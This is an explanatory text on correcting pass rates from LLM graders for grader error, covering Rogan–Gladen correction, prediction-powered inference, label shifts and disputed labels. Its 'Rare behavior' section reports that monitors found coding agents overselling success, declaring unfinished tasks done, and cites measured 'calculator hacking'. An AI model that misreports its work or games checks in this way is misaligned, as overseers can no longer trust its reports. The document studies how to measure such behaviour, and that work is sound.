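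Sending disputed outputs to another model instead of a person mostly saves money. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, a cheap grader, with several language models. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Combining Jev with one of the language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even when the cutoff for getting a second opinion was chosen in hindsight.

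The random sample of unanimous verdicts has to be large enough to catch errors. If 4% of those verdicts are wrong, a sample of 45 has a 16% chance of containing no errors, and the shop needs a sample of about 74 for a 95% chance of catching at least one. People may also have to review most of the items. In a calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items before the combined result was as accurate as human grading.

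The reviewer should give a verdict before seeing the machine's. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in quotations from community conversations. Five people labeled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Crowds chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when the suggestions were hidden and 81–87% when they were shown. Showing them raised GPT-4's F1 score against the crowd's labels from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers were the same. The suggestions did not save time.

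A smaller test suggests that seeing a model's labels has less influence on people. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels on 40 texts, then labeled texts without seeing the model's answers. Agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing the labels. Two annotators are too few to outweigh the larger experiment, but its crowdworkers had a subjective task on which people often disagreed. A support manager checking a reply against a written refund policy may be harder to sway.

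The machine's answers can still help once the reviewer has recorded a verdict. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labeled texts in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgment, and in several cases the model had found something they had missed. Shuffling the queue also helps keep the first verdict independent, because a reviewer who knows that an output was queued because the graders agreed on it can guess that the machine was confident.

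## Correcting a reported pass rate for grader error

People read only a few of the outputs in a large eval, so the reported pass rate is usually the percentage that the grader passed. This is a biased estimate of the percentage that people would pass, and grading more outputs does not remove the bias.

Let *θ* be the true pass rate (the share of outputs that people would pass), *p* the share that the grader passes on average, *q*₁ its sensitivity and *q*₀ its specificity. The grader passes a share *q*₁ of the good outputs and wrongly passes a share 1 − *q*₀ of the bad ones, so

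*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*) = (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)

The refund shop's grader had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60% on the 200 labeled replies, which gives *p* = 0.55*θ* + 0.40.

| True pass rate | Pass rate the grader reports | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | +40 points |
| 50% | 67.5% | +17.5 points |
| 80% | 84% | +4 points |
| 88.9% | 88.9% | none |
| 100% | 95% | −5 points |

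The error in the reported pass rate is the share of outputs wrongly passed minus the share wrongly failed. Lee and colleagues show that the two cancel at only one true pass rate, (1 − *q*₀) ÷ (2 − *q*₀ − *q*₁), which is 88.9% for this grader. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below that value and too low when it is above.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for *θ* gives

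*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) ÷ (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that is as likely to pass a bad output as a good one.

If the shop's grader passes 70% of a new agent's replies, the corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ 0.55 = 54.5%. If it passes 75% of another agent's replies, the corrected rate is 63.6%. The correction widens the gap between the agents from 5 points to 9, because differences in this grader's pass rates are only 55% as large as the real differences.

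An evaluator who only needs to know whether an agent clears a pass mark can adjust the mark for grader error instead of correcting the score, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If the shop wants at least 70% of replies to be truly good, its grader must pass at least 0.55 × 0.70 + 0.40 = 78.5% of them, plus a margin for uncertainty.

The formula can also return impossible answers. A raw rate below 40% would give the shop a negative corrected rate, which suggests that the specificity estimate is wrong or no longer applies. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem in a check of whether recommended items existed in a catalog. On one dataset, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

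### The width of the interval

The shop does not know its grader's error rates exactly, and the corrected rate inherits that uncertainty. With *n* graded outputs, *m*₁ labeled passes and *m*₀ labeled fails, the approximate variance of the corrected rate is

[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀) ÷ *m*₀ + *θ*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ *J*²

Suppose the raw 70% comes from 1,000 replies, and the error rates come from the earlier set of 160 passes and 40 fails.

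| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 graded replies | 0.00021 | 13.7% |
| 40 labeled fails | 0.00124 | 80.6% |
| 160 labeled passes | 0.00009 | 5.7% |

The terms add up to 0.00154. Dividing by 0.55² gives 0.0051, and the square root of that is 0.071. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about ±14 points, so the true pass rate could be from 41% to 69%. Grading an unlimited number of replies would only reduce the margin to ±13 points, because four fifths of the variance comes from the 40 fails. If the shop had ignored grader error, it would have reported an interval of 67% to 73%, which excludes the corrected estimate.

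Lee and colleagues recommend a slightly different interval for small samples. They add one correct and one incorrect verdict to the counts behind each error rate, make a similar adjustment to the raw pass rate, and shift the center. For the shop, the resulting interval runs from about 39% to 67%.

### Which outputs to label

The variance formula also shows where extra labels would help most. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between fails and passes:

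*m*₀ ≈ (1 ÷ *p* − 1) × √*κ* × *m*₁, where *κ* = (1 − *q*₀) ÷ (1 − *q*₁)

The kind of output that the grader gets wrong more often should get more labels, and fails should get fewer when the grader passes most outputs. For the shop, *κ* is 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8 and the ratio of fails to passes is 0.43 × √8 = 1.21, so 200 labels should cover about 110 fails and 90 passes. The margin falls from ±14 points to ±10.

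The rule assumes that both rates are close to 1, and a specificity of 60% is not. Minimizing the variance directly gives about 130 fails and 70 passes, but this only reduces the margin from 10.2 points to 10.0. An equal split gives 10.4. The exact ratio matters much less than having more than 40 fails.

Since the evaluator does not yet know the error rates, Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of, for example, ten passes and ten fails, and use it to calculate the split. Finding the fails again takes the most work. If 45% of replies are bad, the shop has to label about 240 random ones to find 110.

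For that much effort, the shop might do better without the grader. If people labeled 200 random replies from the new agent and counted the passes, the margin of error would be about ±7 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected grader gives a better estimate than this kind of count, assuming the grader can judge an unlimited number of outputs. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even at a true pass rate of 50%, where the grader helps most. With both at 90%, the corrected grader is better for true pass rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

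### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the grader's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also uses them as direct evidence about the agent. People label a random sample of *m* outputs from the test itself, and the evaluator subtracts the grader's average excess on that sample from its pass rate on the rest:

*θ* = *p* − (1 ÷ *m*) × Σ(grader's verdict − human verdict)

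Each verdict counts as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose people label 200 random replies from the new agent and pass 109, while the grader passes 140 of the same replies. The grader's pass rate exceeds the human pass rate by (140 − 109) ÷ 200 = 0.155. Subtracting this from the reported pass rate of 0.70 gives a corrected estimate of 0.545, or 54.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human pass rate on the labeled sample and adds *λ* times the grader's pass rate on the unlabeled outputs minus its pass rate on the labeled ones. Setting *λ* to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. The best value depends on how well the grader's verdicts predict the human ones, and is about 0.54 for the shop. The margins below assume 200 randomly chosen replies with human labels and 1,000 others that only the grader has judged.

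| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | ±10.6 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| PPI | ±6.6 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.8 points |

To reach ±5.8 points without a grader, people would have to label about 285 replies, so the grader saves the shop about 85 labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect grader that does better than chance. It also proves that, for pass/fail labels, optimally tuned PPI++ reaches the lowest variance possible under the paper's assumptions. Rogan–Gladen's disadvantage is largest for weak graders, because it divides by *J*. In the paper's simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, where *J* is 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

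They then estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals on Chatbot Arena, using human votes on 10% of 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average with PPI++, and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen, which is most of the possible range. But the standard formula for a proportion, applied to the 41 to 49 human votes alone, gives a width of only 0.24 to 0.26. The graders were so weak on this task (*J* between 0.14 and 0.46) that adding their verdicts did not narrow the intervals, even with PPI++.

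*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes another method for cases with few labels. It estimates the pass rate and the grader's error rates together, and restricts the error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. The restriction adds a small bias but reduces variance. The mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with comparable methods, which makes a typical error about 5% smaller. A version that treats the grader's confident and unconfident verdicts separately cut the mean squared error by up to 30%.

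### When the labeled outputs differ from the test

PPI's narrower intervals require the labels to be a random sample from the test. The shop's original 200 labels don't meet this requirement because they come from an earlier set of replies. Of those 200 replies, the grader passed 84% and people passed 80%. PPI would subtract the 4-point difference from the new agent's 70% pass rate to give 66%, while Rogan–Gladen gives 54.5%.

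If the grader's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, 54.5% is the better estimate. The old replies were mostly good, so the grader had few bad ones to pass by mistake and overstated the pass rate only slightly on average. The new agent produces many more bad replies, so the overstatement is larger. Lee and colleagues simulated this kind of shift by holding the test set's true pass rate at 50% and varying the labeled set's from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, while PPI became biased. Chen, Lu and colleagues assume random labeling and leave such shifts to future work, so the two papers' recommendations suit different situations.

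| Change since the labeling | Rogan–Gladen with the old labels | PPI with the old labels |
|---|---|---|
| More or fewer outputs are good, but the grader's error rates are the same | Valid | Biased |
| The failures are harder or easier to spot | Biased | Biased |
| The evaluator has replaced the grader | Biased, unless the new grader also judges the labeled outputs | Biased, unless the new grader also judges the labeled outputs |

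The Rogan–Gladen correction relies on fixed error rates to estimate how many passes are wrong, because its only information about the new outputs is their raw pass rate, here 70%. If the new agent's mistakes are subtler and the grader's specificity on them is 50% instead of 60%, the true pass rate is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.45 = 44%. The correction would still give 54.5%, and the grader's verdicts would not reveal the error.

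Rohlfs and colleagues report that when a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual-accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become less accurate. The old model's error rates could not have been used to correct the 11% figure.

The shop can detect some shifts by comparing the grader's pass rates on the labeled and unlabeled replies. In a random sample of 200, a rate of 84% would be very unlikely if the rate among the other replies was 70%. Matching rates are weaker evidence that nothing shifted, because a change in the agent's quality and a change in the grader's errors can offset each other. Labeling a fresh random sample of replies avoids the problem and makes PPI valid.

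### Two models and one set of labels

Labeling a new sample for every model is expensive, so evaluators may want to measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them. This works well for comparing two models if the rates are the same for both. Subtracting one corrected rate from the other cancels the term 1 − *q*₀ and leaves the raw gap divided by *J*. For the agents with raw rates of 70% and 75% on 1,000 replies each, the corrected gap is 9.1 points, with a margin of about ±7.6. This margin is narrower than the ±14 for one agent alone because an error in the specificity estimate moves both corrected rates in the same direction.

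Now suppose the grader's error rates differ between the two agents. Both give good replies 80% of the time, but the second writes tersely, and the grader passes only 85% of its good replies instead of 95%. The raw pass rates are 84% and 76%. Correcting both with the first agent's labels gives 80% and 65.5%, which widens the gap from 8 points to 14.5 when the true gap is zero.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general formula. If Δ*q*₁ and Δ*q*₀ are the differences in the grader's sensitivity and specificity between the unlabeled model and the labeled one, the error in the unlabeled model's corrected rate is

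[*θ* × Δ*q*₁ − (1 − *θ*) × Δ*q*₀] ÷ *J*

where *θ* is the unlabeled model's true pass rate and *J* belongs to the labeled model. A weak grader therefore magnifies any mismatch.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Graders read the reasoning of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key supplied the true labels. Gemma's true accuracy in biology was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. Mistral Large, one of the graders, recognized 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's.

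| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, labels from each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its interval still excluded zero. With the same total number of labels divided between the models, PPI++ gave an estimate in the right direction, but its interval also missed the true value. Part of the mismatch may come from the task, because a model can reach the right answer through reasoning that a grader is right to reject.

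Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model, and the difference between the two, with intervals. This would have given a clear warning in biology, where *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. It would not have done so in mathematics, where the interval for the difference included zero but the shared correction still turned a true gap of 0.3 points into one of −8.9. When the models are close, using labels from both is safer.

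A raw comparison can also be right by chance. On law questions, Mistral Large scored Gemma at 72% and Qwen at 70%, when their true scores were 33% and 31%. The estimated gap was almost exactly right because both scores were about 39 points too high, so the errors canceled.

The same problem arises when an evaluator compares two prompts instead of two models. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, using several kinds of follow-up prompt. Crayton then checked an automatic scorer against another language model's labels. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across the prompts. With 48 responses per prompt, chance could explain much of that spread. On 300 matched cases, a prompt that expressed certainty raised the rate of invented claims over a neutral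 prompt by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

In a second comparison, Crayton corrected each prompt's rate separately and estimated an effect of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labeling the matched cases directly gave an estimate of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. If the budget allows, labeling the outputs being compared is better than correcting the scorer's verdicts on them.

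### Rare behavior

Safety evals often look for rare behavior. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of coding agents and found severe overselling of success, such as declaring an unfinished task done, in 1.8% of sessions. At rates this low, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the grader seems accurate.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 conversations contain misbehavior, and the grader flags 90% of those and 3% of the rest.

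| | Misbehavior | No misbehavior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 90 | 297 | 387 |
| **Not flagged** | 10 | 9,603 | 9,613 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 387 flags, or 23%, are real, and the raw rate of 3.9% is almost four times the true one. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true rate if the error rates are exact: (0.0387 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) = 1%. But if the evaluator estimates the false alarm rate at 3.5%, the corrected rate is 0.4%, and with an estimate of 2.5% it is 1.6%. Estimating the false alarm rate to within half a percentage point would require about 4,500 labeled harmless conversations.

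Having people review the flags usually takes less work. Checking all 387 would confirm 90 cases, so the true rate is at least 0.9%. People also need to review a random sample of unflagged conversations, since some graders miss most failures. If a sample of 300 contains no misbehavior, the rate among unflagged conversations is probably below 1%, so the grader could have missed up to 96 cases and the true rate could be as high as 1.9%.

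Pinterest measures how often its users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if the true rate is 0.1%, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Pinterest therefore writes its grader's prompts to minimize false alarms while keeping detection above a set level. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The grader in the example has a false alarm rate nearly eight times that limit. To find enough violations, Pinterest samples widely viewed and risky-looking content more often and reweights the results. It measures the grader's error rates on a sample drawn the same way, because a convenient set of test cases could misstate them.

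Some behaviors are rarer still. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often a new model would misbehave by having it continue real conversations with an older one. They forecast 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 turns, and the same grader later found 35.2 in real use. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.03% of turns, that would account for 30 of those 35 cases. Using the same grader before and after release tests how well the forecast predicts the measured rate, but not how much of that rate is real misbehavior. OpenAI notes that its graders may be imperfect.

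### Disputed reference labels

All of these methods treat the human label as correct. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) estimated the share of UK police incident logs that contained evidence of substance misuse. Human review reduced the estimate from 12.8% to 5.0%, but a single reviewer made the corrections, so the 5.0% depends on that person's standard. According to the study, the largest adjustments did not involve borderline cases, which makes the direction of the change more credible than its exact size.

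Labels can also be too narrow. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) planted a false claim and labeled each answer by whether it repeated the claim. Graders flagged some answers that had avoided it. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none. In 22 cases the grader had caught a different error, in two the label was wrong, and one was unclear. A correction based on the original labels would have subtracted real errors from the error count.

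When people disagree about the standard itself, there may be no single rate to recover. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at the AI conference NeurIPS in which separate committees judged the same papers. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Inconsistent labels also take away Rogan–Gladen's main advantage. As the true pass rate rises, a larger share of the "fail" labels are mistakes about good outputs. An accurate grader passes those outputs, so its measured specificity falls even though the grader has not changed.

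A few disputed labels can change a corrected rate substantially. Suppose that a second support manager would have passed 8 of the shop's 40 "fails", and that the grader passed those 8 too. Relabeling them as passes leaves sensitivity at 95% but raises specificity from 60% to 75%, so the raw 70% is corrected to 64% instead of 54.5%. Labeling thousands more replies would narrow the interval around either figure, but the shop would still have to decide which manager is applying its policy.
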